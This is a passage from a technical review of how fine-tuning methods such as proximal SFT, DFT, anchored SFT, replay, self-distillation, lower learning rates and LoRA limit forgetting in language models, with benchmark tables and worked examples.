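| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| | SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| | SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Models trained with proximal SFT learned nearly as much maths as those trained with SFT, and kept most of their ability to follow instructions. The KL penalty hardly helped, raising the IFEval score by about a point and slightly lowering both averages. This KL result conflicts with Riemer and colleagues' results, although they used LoRA, much smaller datasets and different tasks, and the two values of β may not be comparable.

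The old copy had to be updated during training for Qwen to improve much at maths. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues kept it fixed at the starting model, no training token's probability could rise more than about 28% above its starting value. Qwen then scored 76.5 on IFEval, better than before training, but its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose only from 11.3 to 13.0. When they updated the copy every four steps, Qwen scored 72.1 on IFEval and 22.5 on AIME, compared with 54.4 and 22.1 for SFT.

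Another variant began with a period of ordinary SFT. It improved maths the most, but IFEval scores fell to 55.1 for Qwen and 33.1 for Llama, about as low as with SFT alone. Much of the damage to instruction following therefore seems to happen early in training, when a KL penalty is also weakest, and the later limit doesn't reverse it.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT, reduces the pushes on unlikely tokens from the very first step. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, cancel the 1/p weight that SFT in effect gives to a reply of probability p. They do so by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

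loss = −weight × ln p, where weight = p

The software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient on the training token's logit has size p × (1 − p), compared with 1 − p in SFT. For a token with probability 0.001, the size falls from 0.999 to about 0.001. It is largest at p = 0.5, so the model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns a moderate probability. The method doesn't need a reference model.

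Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five maths tests rose from 15.9% to 31.6% with DFT, but only to 18.0% with SFT. On the olympiad problems, it scored 15.9% before training, 12.6% after SFT and 27.1% after DFT. The tests measure the skill being trained, so they don't show whether DFT reduces forgetting.

Nothing in DFT holds the model near its start. Its gradient is the same as that of −p, so it maximises the average probability of the training tokens instead of their average log-probability. If 60% of annotators answer B and 40% answer C, SFT settles on the same split, but DFT does best by always answering B. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT drifted far from the starting model when they trained on medical questions. They propose adding a KL penalty:

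loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(start||new)

They tested this with λ = 0.05 by fine-tuning the base models LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions. The table shows average accuracy on tests in the same field as the training data.

| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
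| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The KL penalty made no difference to SFT in maths, but in medicine it prevented almost all learning. This would make sense if the maths training mostly brought out skills the model already had, while the medical questions required new facts and so a larger shift from the base model. But the models also differed between the two fields, which could be part of the reason.

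It is harder to explain why the same kind of penalty helps DFT so much in medicine. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.05, the penalised versions of SFT and DFT end with almost the same values, with C at 0.957 and 0.955. Anchored SFT's advantage must then come from the path training takes or from some other difference between the runs. The paper also reports two different averages for DFT in medicine with 10,000 examples, 29.2 and 26.0, so gaps of a few points are not reliable, but Anchored SFT leads SFT by 8.6 points in that setting.

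Zhu, Su and colleagues compared the two orders of the KL on the medical tests and found that KL(start||new) did better. They attribute this to its tendency to keep the whole starting distribution. The best weight was about 0.1, and at that weight the two orders also differ greatly in the three-answer example.

Full fine-tuning with the anchor took 24% longer than SFT and used 88 gigabytes of memory instead of 39. A LoRA version needed only 41 gigabytes and took 13% longer than full SFT, but its average score in medicine was 39.5 instead of 42.0. The researchers say they didn't systematically examine which abilities a model might lose with their method.

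At least one company has used Anchored SFT on a very large model. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with a penalty weight of 0.1. To save work, the software estimates the penalty at each position from the training token alone:

penalty = start / new − 1 − ln( start / new )

This formula gives KL(new||start) when averaged over tokens sampled from the new model, but here it is averaged over the training tokens, so it gives neither KL(new||start) nor KL(start||new). It discourages large changes in the probability of the training token but ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the training token C has probability 0.55, for example, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.45 is all on the wrong answer A or all on the right answer B.

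### Masking tokens by entropy and KL

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, use drift to decide which tokens to learn from. In each batch, they rank the tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction and by KL(new||start). They mask any token in the top 20% of either ranking, which comes to about 27% of all tokens, given the average overlap they report. The loss is:

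loss = cross-entropy on the other tokens + 0.05 × KL(new||start) − 0.05 × entropy

The last two terms are averages over the masked tokens. At these positions, they train the model to stay close to the starting model and keep its probability spread across possible next tokens, rather than to imitate the training text.

The method is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 maths problems, then applied reinforcement learning with another 43,000. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths competitions.

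| Method | 4B after fine-tuning | 4B after RL | 8B after fine-tuning | 8B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.7 | 43.4 | 31.2 | 46.6 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| DFT | 35.5 | 39.1 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Proximal SFT | 38.6 | 45.9 | 31.1 | 47.8 |
| Entropy-KL masking | 41.7 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 51.1 |

Masking did best in every comparison, though by less than a point for the 4B model before reinforcement learning. DFT and Proximal SFT both did worse than plain SFT at the fine-tuning stage, and Proximal SFT did not improve the 8B model at all. Methods that slow learning on unlikely tokens may need more than 3,000 training examples. DFT and Proximal SFT also changed the weights less than masking did, so Liu and colleagues conclude that minimising drift isn't enough.

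The masking and the penalties seem to help only when used together. Without the two penalty terms, the 4B model averaged 39.4, below plain SFT. With the penalties on every token and no masking, it averaged 39.2.

Liu and colleagues mask tokens where the model is uncertain, whereas Diao and colleagues masked tokens where it was confident of a different token. Liu and colleagues justify their choice by showing that uncertain tokens produce much larger gradients than tokens the model predicts confidently and correctly. But confident mistakes produce larger gradients still, as Ren and colleagues' token energy shows. The two choices may serve different aims, since Diao and colleagues measured forgetting and Liu and colleagues measured maths and tool use. Liu and colleagues didn't test unrelated abilities, so their study can't show whether their masking prevents forgetting.

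### Why the penalty is uncommon

Riemer and colleagues write that KL penalties are not often applied in SFT, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is memory. In full fine-tuning, the penalty can double the memory needed, and a team with just enough hardware to train a model can't easily fit a second copy. But memory doesn't explain why the penalty is also rare with LoRA, where it needs almost no extra memory.

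Developers may also not notice the problem. Riemer and colleagues believe that few of them test a model's general abilities after fine-tuning. A developer who looks only at the new task would see how much learning the penalty prevented, which in medicine was most of it, but would not see the general abilities it preserved.

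## Can the choice of training data limit drift?

The right training data can prevent most forgetting, with or without a drift penalty. A developer can mix text from earlier training into the new examples, and a small amount is often enough. The developer can also train on replies close to those the model would write itself. This requires extra sampling and works only if the model can already come close to a good answer.

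### Why a share of old data changes the optimum

In the two-mode model, which produces old behaviour with probability b, training on new texts alone pushes b to zero. Suppose that a share s of the training texts shows old behaviour instead. If old and new texts don't overlap, the part of the loss that depends on b is:

loss = −s ln b − (1 − s) ln(1 − b)

Its slope is (1 − s)/(1 − b) − s/b, which is zero only at b = s. The trained model therefore produces old behaviour exactly as often as it appears in the data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that this also holds when the texts overlap.

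They also show that the old behaviour has to be in the training data to survive. Suppose a developer sends 10% of requests to the old model and trains a new model only on new texts to handle the rest. Training still removes all the old behaviour from the new model, so the system keeps that behaviour only for the 10% of requests sent to the old one.

A little replay can preserve an ability, even if only 1% of the training text is old. When the share of old text falls from 1 to 0.01, the loss on an old text rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, once per text. Spread over 1,024 tokens, this is 0.0045 nats per token. The model can continue the text as well as before once the first few words have shown what kind of text it is, and a prompt usually gives the same information. The old behaviour may still become rare on ambiguous prompts.

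### How little old text is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. In each run, they fine-tuned one of these models on raw text from one of 12 domains, such as scientific papers, emails or code. The domain text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0 to 5% of the mix. They evaluated each run at the point where the loss on unseen domain text was lowest.

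The main finding is that making pretraining text 1% of the fine-tuning data is enough to prevent forgetting, and that this barely raises the loss on the new domain. In one run, that 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. When domain text was scarce, adding pretraining text could also lower the loss on unseen domain text by reducing overfitting.

They also fitted a formula for the loss on pretraining text:

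loss after = loss before + A × D^c / ( (1 + B × p) × N )^a + E

Here D is the number of domain tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replayed text. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. Forgetting increases with D because the model can train longer on a large dataset before it overfits. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats per token, that the formula gives for the smallest model after training on 30 million tokens.

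| Domain | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |

About 0.05 of each figure is the constant E. Bethune and colleagues explain that this much forgetting occurs even when a model trains only on pretraining text, because the learning rate is higher than it was at the end of pretraining. 1% replay removes about half of the remaining rise after training on Wikipedia, and 96% after training on maths problems, which differ most from web text. The largest model forgets little with or without replay. After training on scientific papers, its loss rises by 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it.

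These results concern loss on raw text, so they don't show that 1% replay would preserve an assistant's test scores. In Riemer and colleagues' LoRA experiments, instruction-tuned models still lost over 5 points when half the training examples were web passages. Training on random web pages probably makes little use of abilities such as following instructions.

The variety of the pretraining text also affects forgetting. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of this text, long runs repeated the same passages many times, so the model overfitted them and forgot more of the rest.

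A developer who fine-tunes one model on several tasks in turn can also replay examples from earlier tasks by mixing them into later training. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, use each example's loss and the time since it was last used in training to estimate how well the model retains it, and replay the least retained examples most often. After training on general instructions and two sets of maths problems, the average scores of three models were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with a fixed replay schedule. Fixed replay scored only 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than no replay, so this sequence of tasks may not have caused much forgetting.

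### When the pretraining data is secret

Few developers publish their pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with text that the starting model writes without a prompt. The average loss on this text is KL(start||new) plus a constant, so ordinary training on it penalizes drift. The penalty covers everything the starting model tends to write, not just the prompts in the new dataset.

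In one experiment, they pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Replaying self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as replaying the real pretraining text. An explicit penalty on KL(start||new) at each replayed token did slightly better than the ordinary loss, probably because it uses the starting model's full distribution instead of a single sampled token. But the replay was much heavier than 1%, since each batch of new text came with a batch of replayed text whose loss counted ten times as much.

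An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from than a base model, because it has mostly learned to write replies, not the prompts that precede them. When given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced documents that looked like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a common-sense test. For replay, they used either the model's own text or the published pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Either source, combined with the KL penalty, almost eliminated forgetting.

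With the ordinary loss, however, replaying the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss made the model learn a second new distribution, whereas the penalty only trains it to keep its predictions unchanged. A developer who replays someone else's data is therefore better off using the penalty.

All three tests are multiple-choice, and pretraining-style documents contain few conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of replay preserves a chat assistant's skills. The sampling method also seems to matter, since Riemer and colleagues got little benefit from self-generated text that wasn't varied enough.

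Replay can't help if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. They cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so this one could store at most 3 megabytes. Developers train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, so this limit could affect real products. In a separate test with models of different sizes, however, replay made more difference than size did.

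### Training on the model's own correct answers

Replay leaves the new examples unchanged. A developer can also replace the replies in those examples with ones closer to what the model would generate, so that learning the task requires less drift.

The simplest version is Self-SFT, which trains on the starting model's own correct answers. Chen and colleagues drew five samples per prompt, or 65,000 for the 13,000 instruction-following prompts, and Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

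This can go wrong, as in the three-answer example. The right answer C starts with a probability of 0.1, so 59% of the time it appears in none of the five samples. The dataset for that prompt then contains only B, the other right answer, and every further pass pushes C's probability closer to zero.

Iterative-SFT draws fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass, so the training data changes along with the model and C has another chance to appear each time. Chen and colleagues tested this on instruction following and general knowledge with two Qwen 2.5 models, training until accuracy on the new task matched that of SFT on a larger model's answers. They found little or no forgetting compared with reinforcement learning.

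The total amount of sampling can still be large, because each pass needs a new set of answers. But the software can generate each set at once, whereas reinforcement learning interrupts training to sample before every update.

Chen and colleagues also saved the replies from a reinforcement learning run and used them for SFT. The resulting models learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with reinforcement learning. The first time, this takes as much sampling as reinforcement learning, but a developer could reuse the replies. All of these methods need a way to check answers, such as known solutions.

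### Letting the model see the demonstration

Many datasets contain good demonstrations but no automatic way to check a new answer. In that case, the model can rewrite each demonstration in its own words. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* by giving the model the question and the demonstration and asking for a new response, including the reasoning.

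Suppose the demonstration is C, and after reading it the model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.48 and C 0.50. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the starting distribution, KL(new||start), is 0.83 nats, compared with 2.30 for a model that always answers C. The demonstration has made the wrong answer A unlikely without ruling out B.

The researchers measured a similar difference with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task. The model's KL(new||start) was 0.68 nats with the demonstration in its prompt and 1.26 nats after SFT on the demonstrations. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. The perfect score is unsurprising because the prompt contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the replies and found valid reasoning in all of them.

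A developer can save one rewritten reply per example and use these replies for ordinary SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues trace this approach to a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. In the tool-use task, it gave better results than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse results than Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, self-distillation.

In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, answers the question without the demonstration. A second copy, the teacher, is given the demonstration and computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher worked less well because it didn't incorporate what the student had learned, and using the student's latest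 weights for the teacher made training unstable.

The table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the average score on six general tests. The starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DFT, the method from the previous section, gives unlikely tokens less weight.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
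| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned the most in all three tasks, and their average score on the general tests fell by at most one point. Their IFEval score fell further after the chemistry training, from 74.3 to 66.8, but SFT lowered it to 35.3.

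The method can also teach new facts, which require a large shift. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which its pretraining data didn't cover. The teacher received both the relevant Wikipedia article and the answer. The student got 89% of the direct test questions fully correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT. When the teacher received only the article, the student's score on the direct questions fell to 75%.

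Self-distillation is particularly useful when the demonstrations leave out the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. SFT on short answers taught it to reason less, and its score fell to 23.5%. With self-distillation, its replies stayed almost as long as before and its score rose to 43.7%.

Each pass requires sampling one reply per example, so training takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the running time of SFT. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text...", even though its prompt contains no such text. Leaving the first few tokens of each reply out of the loss mostly prevents this.

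The teacher's weights follow the student's, so nothing permanently ties either to the starting model. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that, in the two-mode model, self-distillation still keeps some old behaviour if the demonstrator is strong enough.

### Learning from a separate teacher

The teacher can also be a different, usually stronger, model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher scores every token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that ordinary distillation trains the student in situations the teacher tends to reach, which may differ from those the student reaches. For instance, a student that makes an early mistake may have had no training examples of recovering from one.

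The student has to write new replies throughout training, but it receives a signal at every token of each reply instead of a single reward at the end. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that the company matched reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation. Its model reached 70% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. These results are evidence that the method is efficient, but they don't show that it prevents forgetting.

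Better evidence on forgetting comes from using the same method to repair a model after SFT, much as in the last stage of GLM-5's training. The starting model becomes the teacher, and the fine-tuned model answers general prompts. In the table above, this repair recovered about half to four-fifths of the general ability lost to SFT and barely changed accuracy on the new task. Because the repair needs a second stage of training with its own sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that self-distillation can take less time overall.

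### Mixing answers from a whole training run

In trajectory-mixed supervision, from Khan and colleagues, the developer first runs ordinary SFT and saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers every training prompt once. Training then restarts from the original model, using the demonstration 25% of the time and a randomly chosen checkpoint's answer otherwise. The checkpoints' answers are close to the original model's early in the first run and become more like the demonstrations later. The method needs no checker and no stronger teacher other than the one that wrote the demonstrations.

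The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't part of the training.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | Self-SFT | Trajectory-mixed | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 66.9 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 80.5 | 42.7 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.1 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 83.1 | 83.8 |

The mixture preserved almost as much as reinforcement learning did, and its accuracy on the maths problems used for training was within a point of SFT's. The method requires two full training runs and ten sampled answers per prompt.

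Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers must come from different points in training, because answers from the starting model alone, or from the final SFT model alone, did much worse. But each of those comparisons used one answer per prompt, while the mixture used ten plus the demonstration, so some of the benefit could come from having more answers. Ten samples per prompt from the starting model would have been a fairer comparison.

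### What the model cannot sample

In Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT, as in reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. If the right answer has a probability of one in ten thousand, a thousand samples will miss it about nine times out of ten, and a checker can only select from the sampled answers. If the task is entirely new, the missing information has to come from a demonstration or a teacher.

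Self-distillation relies on the model understanding the demonstration in its prompt. In the chemistry task, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, which requires a different kind of reply from the first token onwards.

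Using a separate teacher has similar limits. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only when the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities the student's earlier training didn't provide, not just a higher test score.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly a student can learn an unlikely token. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and another token the rest, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of 0.499 when training minimises KL(teacher||student), but only about 0.007 when it minimises KL(student||teacher). This may be why Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with KL(teacher||student), even though their theory uses KL(student||teacher). With either direction, the student still doesn't learn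 what to write after a token it never samples.

Replay doesn't have this limitation, because the new examples can come from anyone. For a task the model can't yet attempt, a developer could start with SFT on demonstrations mixed with old text, and switch to the model's own answers once some of them are right.

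## Can smaller or restricted weight changes limit drift?

The simplest way to limit drift is to lower the learning rate. In one comparison, a lower rate prevented more forgetting than any of the special methods tested at a higher rate, though it also reduced learning on tasks full of new facts. Other restrictions on the weights, such as training only small added matrices or penalising distance from the starting weights, have worked less reliably, because a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the output.

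### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes, each with a question that requires a medical calculation. The training answers included worked reasoning. They trained for 20 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on MedCalc. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, which test instruction following, school maths and programming.

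The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. (Gemma's general score leaves out HumanEval, which it did badly on before training.)

| Method | MedCalc, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| SFT with L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
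| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With plain SFT, the higher learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. No method at the higher rate kept as much general ability as plain SFT did at the lower rate.

The damage depended on what the model had to write. On ESCI, where the model judges how well a product matches a shopping query, the higher learning rate did little extra harm if the training answers were only labels, without reasoning. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that these answers contain fewer unlikely tokens. The higher rate also did less damage on multiple-choice exams than on tests with written answers.

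They also tried a drift penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 on one of the Qwen models, and it made almost no difference at any of three learning rates. Riemer and colleagues had nearly halved forgetting with the same coefficient, though in a different setup.

TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) is the researchers' own method. Like Dynamic Fine-Tuning, it multiplies each token's loss by a weight that is small for unlikely tokens:

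weight = p^(1/τ)

TALR weights each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's current probability and τ is a typical token loss in the batch, which falls as the model learns. At τ = 1 the weight is p, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. At τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.01. A minimum weight keeps any token from dropping out. At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than SFT, but lowering the rate kept 31 more.

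A learning rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 maths examples, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best trade-off, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ limited its maths performance.

Other researchers found that a low learning rate hurt performance on the new task more. For example, it kept Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT models from reaching their target accuracy. Prashant and colleagues looked for the largest rate that lowered scores on general tests by less than two points. At that rate, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached only 65.8% on questions about the invented authors, compared with 83.5% for ordinary SFT. The gap was smaller on chemistry questions, at 56.7% against 62.5%.

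Training time may explain part of the disagreement. Prashant and colleagues trained for at most five passes over the data, whereas Gemma3-4B at the lowest learning rate did best on MedCalc after about twelve. The tasks also differ. Most of the tokens in the MedCalc solutions were already likely before training, while the model has to learn an invented author's birthplace from scratch.

### Why small steps do less damage

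In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested whether a small learning rate reduces forgetting merely by teaching the model less. They fine-tuned four base models, each with a billion parameters, on assistant dialogues and compared the results at the same training loss. At any given loss, the models trained at higher rates scored worse on six general tests, and their hidden states had rotated further from those of the starting model.

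The reason seems to be that large steps produce more movement for each unit of improvement in the loss. Within a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but the improvement in the loss levelled off. For example, if a step of size s improves the loss by s − s²/2, a step of size 1 gains 0.5, which is 2 units of movement per unit of improvement. A step of size 0.1 gains 0.095, or about 1.05 units of movement per unit of improvement. In this example, many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with about half the movement.

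This comparison used the loss on the training examples, so the models may still have differed in how well they handled new ones.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on forgetting that also depends on step size. If training improves the loss on the new task by Δ in steps of size λ, the loss on old text rises by at most:

k₁ × Δ + k₂ × Δ² × λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit allows some forgetting no matter how small the steps are. Prashant and colleagues object that the proof relies on an approximation whose errors add up from step to step, and with smaller steps, training takes more steps.

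### Tying the rate to the loss

A developer can also vary the rate during training. Prashant and colleagues prove that, for small steps of ordinary gradient descent, the rise in the old task's loss is at most a constant times rate × √loss, where the loss is that of the current batch. Their method, FINCH, keeps this product steady:

rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

The rate is half the base rate when the loss is 4 and twice the base rate when the loss is 0.25, and it has a fixed maximum. Every token still counts fully towards the loss, so the model can learn new names and facts.

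The table compares FINCH with ordinary SFT on the two tasks other than the invented authors. The Galician score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's Galician to the starting model's, with ties counted as partial wins. "General" is the average change on four general tests.

| Starting model | Task | SFT | General | FINCH | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Chemistry | 62.5 | −10.9 | 65.0 | −1.6 |
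| | Galician | 89.0 | −14.3 | 90.0 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chemistry | 55.8 | −9.6 | 56.7 | +1.7 |
| | Galician | 97.0 | −8.5 | 98.5 | −0.5 |

These results are excellent, but the proof may not explain them. It assumes that step size scales with gradient size. The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the steps shrink much less as the training loss falls. This probably also explains why limiting the size of the gradients barely helped. After training on the authors, a limit a hundred times stricter than the standard one reduced Qwen's average drop in score on the general tests only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

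FINCH may work mainly because it takes small steps early in training. Rofin and colleagues found that hidden states rotate fastest in the first steps, and the experiments with Proximal SFT also suggested that damage occurs early. The SFT runs raised the learning rate to its maximum over the first 5% of training. A run with a much longer warm-up would test whether the learning rate needs to follow the loss.

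### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

The right learning rate also depends on how the starting model was pretrained. Springer, Goyal and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that longer pretraining can produce a better base model but a worse fine-tuned one. The effect was stronger when the learning rate for fine-tuning was high.

Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. A high rate keeps a model out of regions where the loss curves sharply, because each step there overshoots the minimum. In simple gradient descent, the overshoot grows with each step once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. As the rate falls, the model can settle in sharper regions, where the same change in the weights raises the loss more.

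One study estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights of pretraining checkpoints and measuring KL(noisy||original) on pretraining text. For Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, this KL stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. When the study fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

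The timing suggests that the cause is the falling learning rate rather than the amount of text. But the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and testing it properly would require pretraining the same model with and without the final decay. A developer who starts from a published model can't change its pretraining, but can choose a lower learning rate for fine-tuning.

### LoRA limits directions, not distance

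LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + B × A

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have about 131,000 entries, 0.8% as many as the full matrix. B normally starts at zero, so the output is unchanged when training begins.

The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how large it can be. At rank 1, the layer's output always shifts along the same line, by an amount that depends on one feature of the input. If that feature is present in nearly every hidden state, the output shifts on nearly every prompt. Palit and colleagues' experiments showed that such a shift can hide a lot of knowledge.

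Rottman, Tonin and colleagues measured how drift depends on adapter rank in reinforcement learning (*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They trained three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 or more as at ranks of 16 or less.

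On Gemma-3-1B-it, they also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning. With or without a drift penalty, the LoRA runs drifted at most about a tenth as far as the full fine-tuning runs. Without the penalty, the reward for full fine-tuning collapsed to zero, while the reward for LoRA was nearly 4 with or without it.

Each run lasted only 300 steps, with one random seed and the same learning rate at every rank. The results show that low ranks drift more slowly, but they don't show whether low ranks would stay close to the base model in a longer run. The researchers also prove an upper bound on the KL that grows with rank, but only for a network with a single layer. They note that in a deep model, small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

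The usual reference for SFT is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) by Biderman and colleagues, whose title gives the main finding. Later results are mostly consistent with this. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in all six of Prashant and colleagues' comparisons, and about 40% less in total. It learned the invented authors and Galician about as well as full fine-tuning did, but on the chemistry questions Qwen reached only 51.7% with LoRA, against 62.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on the invented authors, Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell slightly more with LoRA (16.4 points) than with full fine-tuning (13.9 points).

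The LoRA scores on MedCalc look much worse, probably because of the learning rate. Lin and colleagues seem to have used the same small rates for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, while the lowest rate Prashant and colleagues tried for LoRA was 2 × 10⁻⁴, at least 40 times as high. LoRA's low general average on MedCalc comes from Gemma, which scored exactly 12.41% at both rates, suggesting a fault in the run or its scoring. The two Qwen models averaged 66% at the higher of the two rates, compared with 44% after full fine-tuning.

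LoRA may therefore reduce forgetting, but it doesn't reliably prevent it, as the 15-point loss in Riemer and colleagues' experiments shows.

### Penalties on moving the weights

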